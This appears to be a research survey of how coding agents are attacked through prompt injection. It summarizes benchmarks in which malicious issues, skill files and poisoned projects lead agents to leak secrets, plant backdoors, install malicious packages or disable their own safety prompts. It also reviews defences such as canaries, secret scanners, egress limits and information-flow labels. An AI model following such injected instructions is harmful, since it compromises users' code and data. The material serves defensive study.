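| CARI | 10 kinds of attack | 5 | A chosen package added to the project |
| LivePI | 169 cases | 68 | A package that carries malicious code |
| INFUSE | 56 attacks | 11 | Backdoor insertion, within a group of ten attacks |

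INFUSE is the clearest exception, with leaks making up only a fifth of its attacks. In CodeIPI and LivePI they make up about two fifths, which is close to their share of the real attempts Nakibly and Babo found on GitHub. Benchmark authors may therefore be choosing attacks based on what attackers do as well as what is easy to score.

The benchmarks include few subtle changes to source code. All five except CIPR include attacks on integrity, but most of these leave a trace that the researchers can specify in advance, such as an altered setting, an added key or a particular package. Good scores against these attacks are therefore weak evidence that an agent or a defence would stop a backdoor like the one in the invoice function.

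LivePI's own defence examines each action the agent proposes, then allows it, blocks it or asks a person to review it. In a test with one model, the defence used seven rules written for the test environment and stopped every attack in the benchmark. On ordinary work, it interrupted only 1% of 899 actions. Zhao and colleagues warn that they designed the policy for these particular attacks. Its rules cover actions the agent seldom needs to take, such as reading wallet credentials or changing the firewall, whereas an agent can drop the ownership check just by editing the file the developer asked it to fix.

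## Experiments that compare leaks with planted backdoors

Few benchmarks test both leaks and backdoors on the same agents under the same conditions, which is necessary to find out whether agents let backdoors through more often. The closest comparison is *Trojan Horse* (Yang et al., October 2026), which describes TrojanForge, a program that automatically adds a harmful payload to an ordinary software project. The 384 projects it poisoned make up the benchmark, TrojanBench.

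### Four payloads against four agents

The malicious code in a poisoned project runs while an agent does a legitimate task, such as fixing a bug and running the tests. Yang and colleagues divided 136 open-source projects evenly among four agents: DeepSeek's coding agent, OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenClaw, an open-source assistant. TrojanForge tried to poison the projects with each of four payloads. One emailed secrets to the attacker, one planted a backdoor, one replaced security settings such as encryption keys with the attacker's own (which the paper calls tampering), and one deleted important files.

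| Payload | DeepSeek | Codex | Claude Code | OpenClaw | All projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 94% | 97% | 100% | 91% | 96% (130 of 136) |
| Tampering | 85% | 65% | 74% | 94% | 79% (108 of 136) |
| Leak | 76% | 45% | 41% | 61% | 56% (74 of 132) |
| File deletion | 44% | 85% | 44% | 45% | 55% (72 of 132) |

The backdoor succeeded more often than the leak on every agent. The gap was widest on Claude Code, where all 34 backdoors worked but only 14 of 34 leaks did. Yang and colleagues suggest that a leak is harder to get past an agent because it has to contact an outside server, which gives the agent more to notice.

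That can't be the whole explanation, because deleting files requires no outside contact and succeeded no more often than leaking. Deletion also damages integrity, so the results don't divide neatly between leaks and all other attacks. Agents may be reacting to how odd an action looks during a coding task. Emailing out a password and wiping a project's history both look odd, but changing a settings file may not. Codex doesn't fit this explanation well, since it let through 85% of the deletions but only 45% of the leaks.

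### The effect of trying again

The success rates are high partly because TrojanForge could retry. It made up to three rounds of four attempts on each project, applying what it learned from each failed round to the next, and stopped when an attempt worked. Leaks took about eight attempts per project and backdoors about five. Retries don't explain why backdoors succeeded more often, since leaks had more attempts.

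Retries greatly increase the absolute success rates. Yang and colleagues' baseline was a simpler attack that made a single attempt without studying the project first. Against DeepSeek's agent, it leaked data in 2.9% of projects, compared with 76% for TrojanForge. The 76% figure applies to a persistent attacker who can rehearse against a copy of the victim's agent.

Success rates per attempt can be far lower. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The scenarios included a coding agent directed to insert a backdoor. Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. These figures aren't directly comparable with TrojanForge's, partly because most of the competition's scenarios also required the agent's final message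 to conceal the attack. But they show how a model that resists nearly every attempt can still fail against someone who keeps trying.

TrojanForge also tailored each attack to its payload, so the main results compare four separately optimised attacks. In a smaller test, Yang and colleagues took projects that had successfully leaked data and replaced the leak with file deletion, without adapting the attack further. The deletion worked in 18 of 51 projects with Claude Code and 16 of 41 with DeepSeek's agent. Putting a backdoor into those same projects would have given a cleaner comparison with leaks than the main experiment does.

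### What counted as a backdoor

Before the agent starts its task, TrojanForge's backdoor check records the parts of the project that control logins, accounts and permissions, and confirms that they contain none of the attacker's markers. A marker might be a hidden administrator account or a token that lets its holder skip the login. After the task, it examines the same parts again. The backdoor counts as a success if a marker has appeared and the agent hasn't detected the attack.

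Yang and colleagues tested their checks for false alarms by having agents do the same tasks on clean copies of 80 projects. Ordinary work didn't trigger the checks, which is strong evidence that the backdoors in the results are real. However, a search for known markers would miss an invoice function that no longer verifies who owns the invoice.

Malicious code already in the project created these backdoors when the agent ran it, so the agents didn't write them. The 96% success rate therefore measures how often agents ran the code without catching it, after several attempts by the attacker. It doesn't measure how often an injected instruction can cause an agent to write a flawed function, as in the invoice example.

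The experiment also had no human reviewer or code scanner. A reviewer might easily spot a new administrator account among the changed lines, in which case many of the 130 backdoors would never reach users. A firewall that blocked outgoing email would have stopped these leaks but not the backdoors. The usual defences could lower both rates considerably, and it isn't clear which would fall further.

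### The same projects on different agents

Yang and colleagues then took the projects that had worked against one agent and ran them on the other three without further changes. This reversed the result, with leaks succeeding 59% of the time and backdoors only 36%. File deletion also succeeded more often than tampering (63% versus 44%).

Averaging the paper's detailed results for each receiving agent shows where the reversal came from:

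| Agent receiving the project | Leaks built for other agents | Backdoors built for other agents |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 65% | 30% |
| Codex | 63% | 57% |
| Claude Code | 32% | 29% |
| OpenClaw | 77% | 28% |

DeepSeek's agent and OpenClaw account for most of the difference. On Claude Code and Codex, leaks were only slightly ahead.

Yang and colleagues offer two explanations, one of which is selection. Since leaks were harder to achieve, the ones that worked may have been unusually good attacks. Nearly every backdoor worked, so the weaker ones were included too. A rough calculation supports this. Out of 100 projects, about 56 would yield a working leak, and 59% of those would also work on another agent, leaving 33. About 96 would yield a working backdoor, and 36% of those would also work on another agent, leaving 34. An attacker who started with the same projects would end up with about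 as many portable leaks as portable backdoors.

The other explanation is that sending an email or deleting a file works in much the same way everywhere, while the backdoors depended more on the details of each project and on how a particular agent read and edited its code. A different agent might do the same task in a way that never sets the backdoor off, in which case the failure wouldn't show that the agent had noticed anything.

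The detailed results give some support to this second explanation. An agent consists of a model and the software around it, which supplies the tools and carries out the model's actions. The researchers ran DeepSeek's V4-Flash model inside the software of the other three agents. Only 7 of the 32 backdoors that had worked against this model in its usual software worked in each of the new ones, compared with 22 or 23 of the 26 leaks. The model was the same, so better judgement is unlikely to explain the drop, especially an improvement that affected only backdoors. Some attacks might have failed a second time even on the original agent, since one success was enough to keep a project, but this applies to leaks as well. The gap was much smaller for Codex's usual model, GPT-5.6-Luna. In the other agents' software, 38% of the leaks built for it still worked, compared with 26% of the backdoors.

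Comparing models within the same software supports the same conclusion. Inside Codex's software, 76% of the leaks in TrojanBench worked against V4-Flash but only 31% worked against Anthropic's Opus 4.8. For backdoors, the figures were 29% and 28%. If agents had caught most of the backdoors that failed, Opus 4.8 should probably have stopped more backdoors than V4-Flash, as it did with leaks. It seems more likely that many of the failed backdoors never ran, though GPT-5.6-Luna is again an exception, since 57% of the backdoors built for other agents worked against it.

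So the replay results are weak evidence that agents notice backdoors more readily than leaks. But they suggest that this kind of backdoor would be less reliable than the 96% figure implies for an attacker who doesn't know which agent a company uses.

### Malicious issues

The attack can also come in the request itself. *IssueTrojanBench* (Singh, Yang and Chen, 2026) tested Cursor, Claude Code and Codex Desktop with malicious issues, using four categories of attack and six delivery routes, including comments and PDF files. In 66.5% of runs, the attack got past all the guardrails in the model and the surrounding software.

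That figure comes from 4,176 runs based on only six original issues from two Python projects. In Promptfoo's *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents*, researchers made 696 variants of these issues and ran each one on six combinations of agent and model. The large number of runs is therefore weak evidence of how agents would handle issues from other projects.

The success rate depended heavily on what the attacker wanted. *IssueTrojanBench and the Malicious Issue Attack Surface* (2026), a blog post about the benchmark, gives the results by category:

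| What the issue made the agent do | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Install a malicious package | 96.6% |
| Change its configuration to turn off safety prompts | 84.7% |
| Create a hidden script that would run later | 59.8% |
| Overload the machine with processes | 24.9% |

None of these attacks leaks a secret or plants a flaw in the application's own code, so the benchmark can't show whether leaks are easier to stop. The results partly support the idea that agents object to actions that look odd. Attacks that had the agent install a package, a normal part of programming, almost always worked, while attempts to overload the machine usually failed. But getting the agent to turn off its own safety prompts also worked most of the time, though an agent has little ordinary reason to do that.

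Singh and colleagues found that almost all refusals came from the models rather than the agent software. The OpenAI models they tested were broadly vulnerable, while Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 was more selective and blocked more of the high-impact actions. TrojanBench similarly found that switching models within the same software changed the average success rate by 22 to 31 percentage points, while switching the software around the same model changed it by at most 9 points.

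### Other comparisons by payload

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, put 471 real attack commands into skill files, which are folders of instructions and scripts that teach an agent a procedure. They gave the files to Google's Gemini CLI and Alibaba's Qwen Code, and grouped the commands by purpose using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. Exfiltration succeeded in 67% of runs (88 of 131), the lowest rate of the eleven groups. Persistence, meaning changes that keep an attacker's access in place, succeeded in 77% (74 of 96).

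Almost all of that difference came from Qwen Code, which accepted 39% of the exfiltration commands and 60% of the persistence commands. Gemini CLI accepted 96% and 94%, respectively. Qwen Code also accepted 70% of the commands for obtaining credentials, a much higher share than for sending data out. This fits the researchers' view that agents trust local commands but are somewhat wary of sending data elsewhere. TrojanForge explains its leaks in a similar way.

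The comparison calls for caution for two reasons. First, a run counted as a success if the agent said it would execute the command. Each run was limited to two minutes, and the researchers confirmed that the command had executed in only one of 5,629 runs. Second, the AI judges' scores varied widely for Qwen Code, the agent responsible for the gap. One judge scored the attack as successful in 22% of its runs and another in 95%. The majority verdict closely matched a human annotator's on a sample of disputed runs, which makes the overall rate more credible than any single judge's. Even so, the uncertainty ranges for exfiltration and persistence overlap when the two agents' results are combined.

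Attempts to leak data also rarely succeeded in a study of computer-use agents, which operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. *SIR* (2026) tested three models on 50 attacks. Among the categories with at least ten cases, exfiltration had the lowest success rate on every model, at 20% on one and 10% on the other two. Deleting files and tampering with them both succeeded more often. With so few cases, one or two different outcomes could change the ranking.

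The clearest result in the other direction comes from *ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested personal assistants with access to files, email and code in five lines of work, including software engineering. Exfiltration succeeded most often of the five harmful actions tested, at rates from 65% with Sonnet 4.6 to 93% with GPT-5.1. Changing a configuration or other file worked less often, about a third of the time with Sonnet 4.6.

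The difference probably lies in how the leaks happened. After the agent had read the attacker's text, the user asked it for documents such as release summaries and email drafts. The agent could leak private information by including it in those documents, without running a strange command or contacting an unfamiliar server. Wei and colleagues found that agents doing infrastructure work were the easiest to attack, partly because they legitimately need to share technical details.

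The experiments also included attacks in which the agent had to forward credentials, which is another way to violate confidentiality. Sonnet 4.6 never forwarded credentials, although it leaked other information in 65% of cases. An agent's resistance seems to depend more on whether the harmful step looks like part of the job than on whether the attack is a leak or an integrity violation. Private details in a requested summary and a missing check in a requested bug fix are both hard to notice because they occur in work the user asked for.

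## Experiments on patches that pass their tests and are still unsafe

Tests are usually the first check on an agent's bug fix, but they are poorly suited to finding harmful code. They can confirm that the code does what was required, but they rarely exercise a backdoor, because it adds behaviour nobody asked for. They reveal a missing permission check only if somebody wrote a test that depends on the check.

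SWE-bench, a widely used collection of real bugs from open-source Python projects, uses two groups of tests to check an agent's fix. The first group fails before the fix and should pass after it. The second group passes before the fix and should still pass afterward, which shows that the agent broke nothing else the tests cover. The invoice function with no ownership check would pass both groups, unless the second included a test in which one customer requests another's invoice.

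*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites. An agent wrote a function that checks a password against the stored one. The function gave correct answers, but it returned immediately for accounts without a usable password. An attacker could use the difference in response times to work out which usernames exist. The code passed the functional tests because they checked the answers but didn't measure response times.

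### Attacks that leave the tests passing

In *When “Correct” Is Not Safe*, Peng, Song and colleagues (2025) gave the name "functionally correct yet vulnerable" to coding agents' patches that fix the reported bug and pass every test but contain a flaw that an attacker could exploit. They describe their October 2025 study as the first systematic analysis of the threat, although a paper on a similar attack, SWExploit, had appeared the month before.

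They tested four models in three agent frameworks (the software around the model), using only SWE-bench bugs that each combination could already fix. The attacker could write in the issue but had no other access, and got one attempt. An attack succeeded if the patch passed all the tests and an AI judge found the intended flaw in it. The results varied greatly between the four types of flaw:

| Intended flaw | Lowest success rate of the 12 combinations | Highest |
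|---|---|---|
| Exposing sensitive information, such as writing passwords to a log | 15.0% | 56.3% |
| Letting a stranger's script run in another visitor's browser | 0% | 27.4% |
| Letting a user's input run as program code | 0% | 13.8% |
| Letting a user's input alter a database query | 0% | 2.8% |

Peng and colleagues suggest that exposing information worked best because agents often add logging for debugging, so the request looked harmless. They think agents have learned to avoid the more obviously dangerous operations. In TrojanBench and ClawSafety, attacks also tended to succeed when the harmful step looked like part of the task.

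The combined success rate for the four flaws ranged from 18.1% to 62.9%. A bug appears to count as a success if any of the four attacks on it worked, so these rates overstate the chance that a single attack succeeds. The average rate across the four flaw types and four models was between 10% and 15%, depending on the framework.

Code that logs passwords causes a leak only once the software is running. During the session, the agent just edits a file. In another experiment, the researchers replayed an agent's steps from a run without an attack, then had the agent write the final patch with the malicious issue in its context. For the model Kimi K2, the attack that exposes information still succeeded on 47.5% of bugs, compared with 54.2% without the replay. A monitor that watched only which files the agent opened and which commands it ran before the patch would have had nothing unusual to detect.

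Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities*, took 150 SWE-bench bugs and wrote five malicious versions of each issue. Each version was meant to produce a different flaw, such as running an attacker's command or protecting sensitive data with a weak hash. An attack succeeded if the patch passed the tests and contained the flaw in code that would actually run. The researchers also confirmed the flaws by triggering them in a controlled environment. The success rate averaged 51.7% across three models. However, the benchmark includes only issues that had already produced the intended flaw with a different model, so an attacker's first draft might succeed much less often.

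Based on the published rates, 64% to 72% of patches with the planted flaw passed the tests, depending on the model, compared with 60% to 76% of those without it. Passing was therefore almost no evidence that a patch was free of the flaw. The attacks also did not make agents noticeably worse at fixing bugs. GPT-5-Mini fixed 63.5% of bugs when attacked, up from 55.3%, possibly because the malicious issues contained more detailed guidance.

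Trad and colleagues then gave Claude Opus 4.5 the 206 issues that had worked against all three models, and 85.4% of them worked again. These were the most effective attacks in the benchmark, so the high rate doesn't show that Opus 4.5 was more vulnerable than the others. But both studies suggest that models that are better at following instructions may also follow malicious ones more readily. Stronger models have since replaced the models in both studies, so the exact rates may no longer hold.

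### Unsafe code when nobody attacks

Agents also write unsafe code by accident. On the SWE-bench bugs that Peng and colleagues used, up to 6.0% of patches had one of the four flaws without any attack, depending on the model and framework.

Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, examined such accidents more closely. They ran seven agent frameworks, all using the older model GPT-4o-mini, on 150 tasks that involved writing secure code or repairing a known vulnerability. They then checked each result at four levels:

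- **Level 0:** the code has no syntax errors.
- **Level 1:** it passes the available functional checks, including any tests.
- **Level 2:** a code scanner called Bandit finds no high-severity weakness.
- **Level 3:** a score for how exploitable the code looks stays below a threshold. The score rises when, for example, the same patch contains both outside input and a dangerous operation.

Level 3 estimates the risk from patterns in the code, without attacking it. A "silent failure" passes levels 0 and 1 but has a real security problem that level 2 or 3 detects. Of 1,030 usable results, 252 were candidate silent failures, and manual review confirmed 170.

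In 82 of the 170 cases, the agent left out a protection that the task required, often by keeping a dangerous operation already in the code. In another 36, it added a protection that an attacker could get around. In the remaining 52, it introduced a new problem. These were 41 vulnerabilities, 10 passwords or keys written directly into the code, and one flaw in a test file. Of the 52, 32 were in configuration. Some were in extra files the agents produced alongside the repair, which a reviewer focused on the repaired function might not read closely.

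The 52 new problems are about 5% of the usable results. This is close to the highest accidental rates on SWE-bench, but the tasks and methods differ too much to treat 5% as a general estimate. The study may also have missed flaws like the one in the invoice function, because people reviewed only what the scanner or the risk score had flagged, and a missing ownership check may not involve any operation that looks dangerous.

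Accidental flaws are much more common in work where security is easy to get wrong. Two benchmarks cover such work, and neither includes an attacker. SusVibes, the benchmark in Zhao and colleagues' study, consists of 186 features that human developers had once implemented with a vulnerability. *SecureVibeBench*, by Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), recreates 105 situations in which people introduced memory errors into C or C++ programs.

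| Study | Work | Attack | Unsafe results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Ordinary bug fixes | No | 0–6.0% of patches |
| Peng and colleagues | The same bug fixes | Yes | 18.1–62.9% of bugs |
| Trad and colleagues | Ordinary bug fixes | Yes | 48.5–54.0% of attempts |
| Chen and colleagues | Changes where people had made memory errors | No | 49% of the best agent's working solutions |
| Zhao and colleagues | Features where people had left vulnerabilities | No | 79% of the best agent's working solutions |

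An agent doing risky work without being attacked can therefore produce unsafe code more often than an attacked agent fixing ordinary bugs. Claude Sonnet 4, the model in the last row, had accidental flaws in only 4.3% of its working patches in one framework that Peng and colleagues tested. Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of tasks and from how flaws were detected, since one study used security tests and the other used an AI judge.

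The rates from the two benchmarks of risky work don't apply to everyday programming, because every task comes from a place where a person had already made a security mistake. The 49% figure also includes warnings from a scanner. When Chen and colleagues checked 120 pieces of flagged code by hand, about half were harmless, 39% were risky under certain conditions, and 11% were clearly vulnerable. Counting only working solutions also affects the rates, since fewer than half of the best agent's attempts in SecureVibeBench worked.

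Better programming ability hasn't removed the problem. *SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT 5.6 Sol, which solves about 96% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench. On SusVibes, GPT 5.6 Sol had a wider gap between working and secure solutions than a much smaller model trained specifically to write secure code.

### Telling an attack from a mistake

Models sometimes write unsafe patches without being attacked, which makes it harder to recognise a deliberate flaw as an attack. For Kimi K2, the share of bugs that ended with a patch exposing sensitive information rose from 0.8% without an attack to 54.2% with one. For Qwen3-Coder, it rose only from 9.5% to 19.0%.

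Suppose one issue in a thousand is malicious. If Kimi K2 wrote a patch with this flaw, the chance that an attack caused it would be about 6%. For Qwen3-Coder it would be about 0.2%, because that model so often makes the same mistake without an attack. One in a thousand is probably far too high for GitHub as a whole, given how few hidden attacks Nakibly and Babo found there. A reviewer should fix the flaw either way, but would have little reason to look for an attacker without other evidence of one.

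Different agents also make the same mistakes. On 26 tasks in Bai and colleagues' study, at least three of the seven frameworks produced the same type of vulnerability. These shared vulnerabilities accounted for 107 of the 170 confirmed cases. All seven frameworks used the same model, so this is weak evidence about how other models would behave. But when several agents make a particular mistake without any attacker, a reviewer who finds that mistake in a patch can infer little about whether someone intended it.

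This gives an attacker deniability, and AI reviewers can be too willing to accept an innocent explanation. Trad and colleagues gave four models the issue, the patch and the results from code scanners, then asked whether the request was malicious. The best of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was right 75.8% of the time. The researchers also studied 600 attacks that the models had missed:

- In 359 cases, the model took the harmful code for part of a normal repair or feature.
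- In 161, it was looking for an explicit statement of malicious intent.
- In 19, it recognised the danger but put it down to poor engineering.

Poor engineering often explains why an agent writes unsafe code. In those 19 cases, the model wrongly treated that explanation as a reason to classify the request as harmless.

### Would better security tests solve this?

Projects could add security tests to catch the flaws that functional tests miss, and these can be very effective. The tasks in SusVibes have on average 67 functional tests and only three or four security tests, yet 79% of the Claude Sonnet 4 solutions that passed the functional tests failed the security tests.

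The security tests in SusVibes came from projects that had already found and fixed the vulnerability. Zhao and colleagues also confirmed that the tests failed on the vulnerable code and passed on the repaired version. For each task, Chen and colleagues similarly used a program that triggers one known flaw. Such a program cannot find other vulnerabilities, so they used a scanner to look for new ones.

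Tests written in advance work best for flaws that look much the same in every project. Testers can send the same hostile inputs to many websites and check whether any input alters a database query or runs a script. Tools can also detect many memory errors, whatever the program is for. Scanners have a similar strength. In Trad and colleagues' study, Semgrep was better at finding flaws that used a recognisably dangerous operation than flaws that depended on context, but overall it flagged only 32% to 40% of the successful attacks.

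The missing ownership check is harder to test for because somebody first has to specify who may see which invoice. Raising test coverage may not help, because coverage measures which lines the tests run, and a missing check has no line to run. A backdoor does add code, so a coverage report might show lines that the tests never reached, but tests can also leave ordinary error handling unreached. Even a test that runs the backdoor's code can pass if the backdoor responds only to a password that the tester doesn't know.

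Zhao and colleagues had an agent predict the risks of each task before it started programming. It picked about seven weakness types per task from a list of all those in the benchmark. Most tasks had only one correct type, but for the solutions that worked and were insecure, its picks covered only 56% of the correct types. Telling the agent the correct type in advance raised the share of tasks it solved securely from 11.8% to only 15.1%. A developer who knows that a feature has an access-control risk still has to work out who should be blocked from which actions.

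Training can make models' code somewhat more secure. Wang and colleagues found that GPT 5.6 Sol's secure solutions more often included planning and testing for the relevant security requirement than its insecure ones did. They trained a smaller model to do the same, which raised the share of tasks it solved securely from 7.7% to 19.2% on 78 SusVibes tasks involving weakness types absent from its training. Even then, only half of its working solutions were secure, and the tests covered only flaws that somebody had already discovered.

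Deliberate flaws could be even harder for tests to catch. A project's existing security tests may happen to cover an accidental flaw, but an attacker can read a public project's tests first and choose a flaw that none of them covers.

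## Tests of leak detection and information-flow control

A project can test for a missing ownership check only after someone has specified who may see which invoice. Checking for leaks should take less preparation, because a company often knows before any task begins which data is secret and where it may go. Several kinds of leak check rely on this knowledge, and their success depends on how much of it someone could specify in advance.

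### Canaries

The canaries that benchmarks use to score leaks also work as a defence. A company saves a random string in a file that no legitimate task needs, then searches outgoing messages and logs for that string. It can do this without knowing what its real secrets look like or who might want them.

False alarms are extremely unlikely, so a match almost certainly means that something copied the canary. A random 128-bit canary has 2^128 equally likely values, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Suppose the company searches a trillion gigabytes of traffic, which is about 10^21 characters and gives the canary about as many possible starting positions. The chance of an accidental match at any one position is at most 1 in 3.4 × 10^38, so the chance of one anywhere in the traffic is at most about 3 in 10^18. This holds even if the traffic is repetitive, because the company chose the canary at random.

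The absence of a match is much weaker evidence that nothing leaked than a match is of a leak. An attacker may take only the real token and leave the canary, and an exact search will miss a canary that was altered on the way out.

Canaries can also track dangerous text. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. Claude sent out credentials in 24 of 25 repeated runs. Staff then shared the prompt on Slack, where some of the company's agents could read it. They added a canary to the discussion to detect whether any agent picked up the text.

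### Secret scanners

A company that knows its exact token can search for it. To find secrets that nobody has listed, it needs a scanner, and someone has to specify what secrets usually look like. The scanner compares text with known patterns, such as the fixed length, fixed prefix and limited character set that many services use for their keys. Some scanners also flag any string that looks random, or check whether a word such as "password" appears nearby.

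A scanner's precision is the share of its alarms that point to real secrets, and its recall is the share of the real secrets that it finds. In *Secrets That Survive Everything*, Gorijala (2026) measured both for nine scanners. The secrets came from about 2,000 web applications at one organisation, 113 of which were sending working credentials to visitors' browsers. An AI model and a human analyst found 194 secrets in the code of those applications.

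| Scanner | Secrets found | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecretSifter | 151 | 24 | 86.3% | 77.8% |
| TruffleHog | 71 | 8 | 89.9% | 36.6% |
| SecretFinder | 63 | 1,402 | 4.3% | 32.5% |
| JSluice | 62 | 89 | 41.1% | 32.0% |
| Titus | 40 | 11 | 78.4% | 20.6% |
| JSMiner | 12 | 6 | 66.7% | 6.2% |
| Nuclei | 7 | 0 | 100% | 3.6% |
| Sensitive Discoverer | 7 | 8 | 46.7% | 3.6% |
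| Cariddi | 2 | 0 | 100% | 1.0% |

All nine scanners missed 27 of the secrets (13.9%), which only the human analyst found. The true share could be higher, since the benchmark leaves out any secret that both the model and the analyst missed.

Gorijala developed SecretSifter, so its large lead calls for some caution. However, the study also tested four of its rivals with six extra rules for formats common in the benchmark. These rules raised TruffleHog's recall from 7.0% to 49.6% on a subset of 129 secrets. The increase shows how much a scanner depends on someone describing the right formats in advance. The exact rates may not apply elsewhere, because the organisation relied heavily on Microsoft's cloud services and the scanners searched compressed browser code, not an agent's outgoing messages.

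An earlier comparison of nine tools, *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (2023), also found that high precision and high recall were hard to combine. GitHub's scanner had the best precision, at 75%, but found only 6% of the secrets. Five tools had a precision below 7%. The two studies used different secrets, so the difference between their results doesn't measure progress.

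A scanner can miss a secret even when it has a rule for the secret's format. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, Mishra (2026) placed artificial credentials in different contexts, such as a settings file or a web address. In ten ordinary contexts, the rules in Mishra's own scanner recognised at least 99.7% of them. The rate fell to 52% when a credential ended in one particular character, as about one in 64 keys for one email service should. When credentials appeared in one common position in code, another scanner, Gitleaks, missed every instance of six of the nine types it normally detected.

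These were mistakes in the rules, and maintainers can fix them. Mishra's first fix created a new fault, but a second one worked. The study also measured the recall of three scanners, which ranged from 60% to 100%. Because it covered only ten types of credential, none of the differences between scanners was statistically significant.

A suspected secret is fairly easy to confirm. TruffleHog can test whether a key works with the service that issued it, although Mishra had to turn this feature off for the tests. To confirm a suspected backdoor, someone first has to work out what the code should have done.

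### Limits on outgoing connections

A company can also restrict where an agent sends data. It lists the destinations that the work requires, and a firewall or proxy (a program that relays network traffic) blocks connections to any others. Nobody has to identify the secrets, and their form doesn't matter, so a paraphrased business plan is blocked just as a token would be if its destination isn't on the list.

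Limits on an agent's surroundings can also block a leak regardless of the agent's reasons. In Anthropic's exercise, the malicious instruction came from the agent's own user, so defences that look for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's surroundings would have worked, either by blocking the connection or by keeping the credentials out of reach.

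But an attacker may also have an account at a permitted destination. An outside researcher showed Anthropic that Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, could be made to upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the connection because the product has to contact Anthropic's servers to function. As Anthropic put it, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." The company changed the proxy to check whose credentials accompany each request as well as its destination.

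This kind of leak can also be hard to find afterwards. Anthropic notes that once a malicious tool result has steered an agent into sending data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. In the invoice example, a token sent to the wrong account on a service the company uses every day might not stand out in the session log the way one sent to an unknown server would.

Giving an agent read-only web access doesn't prevent leaks, because a request for a page also sends information to the server. Kim and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI agents with read-only access exchanged messages through a public wiki.

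### What pattern searches and destination lists miss

Any check that searches for a known string or pattern has trouble with transformed data, such as encrypted or encoded secrets. In Gorijala's benchmark, 37 of the 194 entries were encrypted settings whose secrets appear only after decryption, so scanners that just read the code could not recover them. Mishra's tests did not cover encoded secrets, which the paper describes as the most likely place to find another group of failures.

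Some secrets have no recognisable form. A password someone made up, a customer's name or the name of an unreleased product may look like any other word. A company can mark the file that contains such information, but a general scanner has no pattern for it.

Covert channels, which carry information through features nobody meant for communication, are even harder to catch. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026), which describes a flow-control system for agents, excludes signals sent through timing from its proofs. It is therefore uncertain how much information a determined attacker could get past even a well-designed check. But the attacker would have to do much more than persuade an agent to send a token to a stranger, which is all that many of the benchmark attacks attempt.

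### Labels that travel with the data

Flow labels address some of these failures by recording where data came from instead of what it looks like. If an agent summarises a confidential plan, the summary inherits the plan's label, even if it shares no sentences with the original. Someone must first decide who may read each source, which sources to trust, and which actions to check.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* introduced FIDES, a system that keeps a secrecy label and an integrity label for everything the agent has read. Before each tool call, FIDES compares these labels with a policy. It also hides data in variables, and it can have a second model without tool access read a variable and extract an answer in a fixed format.

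In tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks with planted injections, FIDES stopped every attack when its policies were enforced, but some attacks succeeded when they were not. With the policies enforced, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with o1, an early reasoning model.

CaMeL, another early system, fixes the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. As Girrens and Wang explain, one model turns the user's request into a program, and a second model reads the untrusted text but cannot change that program. Each piece of data carries a record of its origin and permitted recipients, and every tool has its own policy. These policies can enforce rules that simple labels cannot, such as requiring a payment's account number to come from a particular source. But CaMeL's protection depends on someone writing each policy correctly.

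Both systems work best with tools whose effects are clear in advance, such as one that sends an email. A coding agent mostly uses the command line, where one short command can start several programs that read many files and contact other machines. Kim and colleagues built Flowsh for this case. Instead of predicting what a command will do, it runs the command and controls the effects:

1. The command starts with a label that combines the labels of everything the agent has read so far.
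2. As the command runs, Flowsh records every file it opens and every server it contacts, and adds their labels to the command's label.
3. Before a network request leaves the machine, a proxy checks whether data with that label may go to that destination. It leaves forbidden requests unsent, and the agent can ask the user to approve another try.
4. Changes to files go into a temporary layer. When the command ends, Flowsh applies them if the policy allows all of them. Otherwise it asks the user to accept or discard the whole set.
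5. Changed files keep their new labels, so the restrictions still apply if another session uses the files later.

Flowsh's labels are deliberately cautious. If a command opens a confidential file, Flowsh treats everything the command sends afterwards as possibly confidential. In the tested setup, it blocked a request only if the command's label was untrusted and the destination was not allowed to read the data. It could therefore miss an accidental leak by an agent that had not read any untrusted text. Kim and colleagues describe a stricter setting that would block such leaks but lead to more approval requests.

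### How Flowsh performed

Kim and colleagues wrote 17 ordinary tasks, such as answering email, planning a week and sorting through GitHub issues, and took another 89 from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a public benchmark of command-line work. They also wrote 19 attack cases, of which 11 were attempts to overwrite a protected file and eight were attempts to send private data to the attacker's server.

In the attack test, the researchers let the attacker dictate everything the model did once the injected text reached it, so a defence couldn't succeed just because the model refused. They ran each task three times with GPT-6.2 Sol and compared Flowsh with four other setups. Three were sandboxes, which confine a program to certain files and connections. The fourth used labels but assumed that the output of every command was private and untrusted.

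| Defence | Own tasks completed | Approval requests per completed task | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Approval requests per completed task | Successful attacks with no one to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox that allows everything | 96.1% | 6.7 | 77.5% | 9.7 | 51 of 51 |
| Sandbox based on Claude Code's settings | 76.5% | 5.7 | 64.4% | 10.0 | 3 of 39 |
| Read-only sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 1.9% | 0 | 0 of 39 |
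| Simple labels | 60.8% | 1.8 | 67.8% | 9.4 | 0 of 32 |
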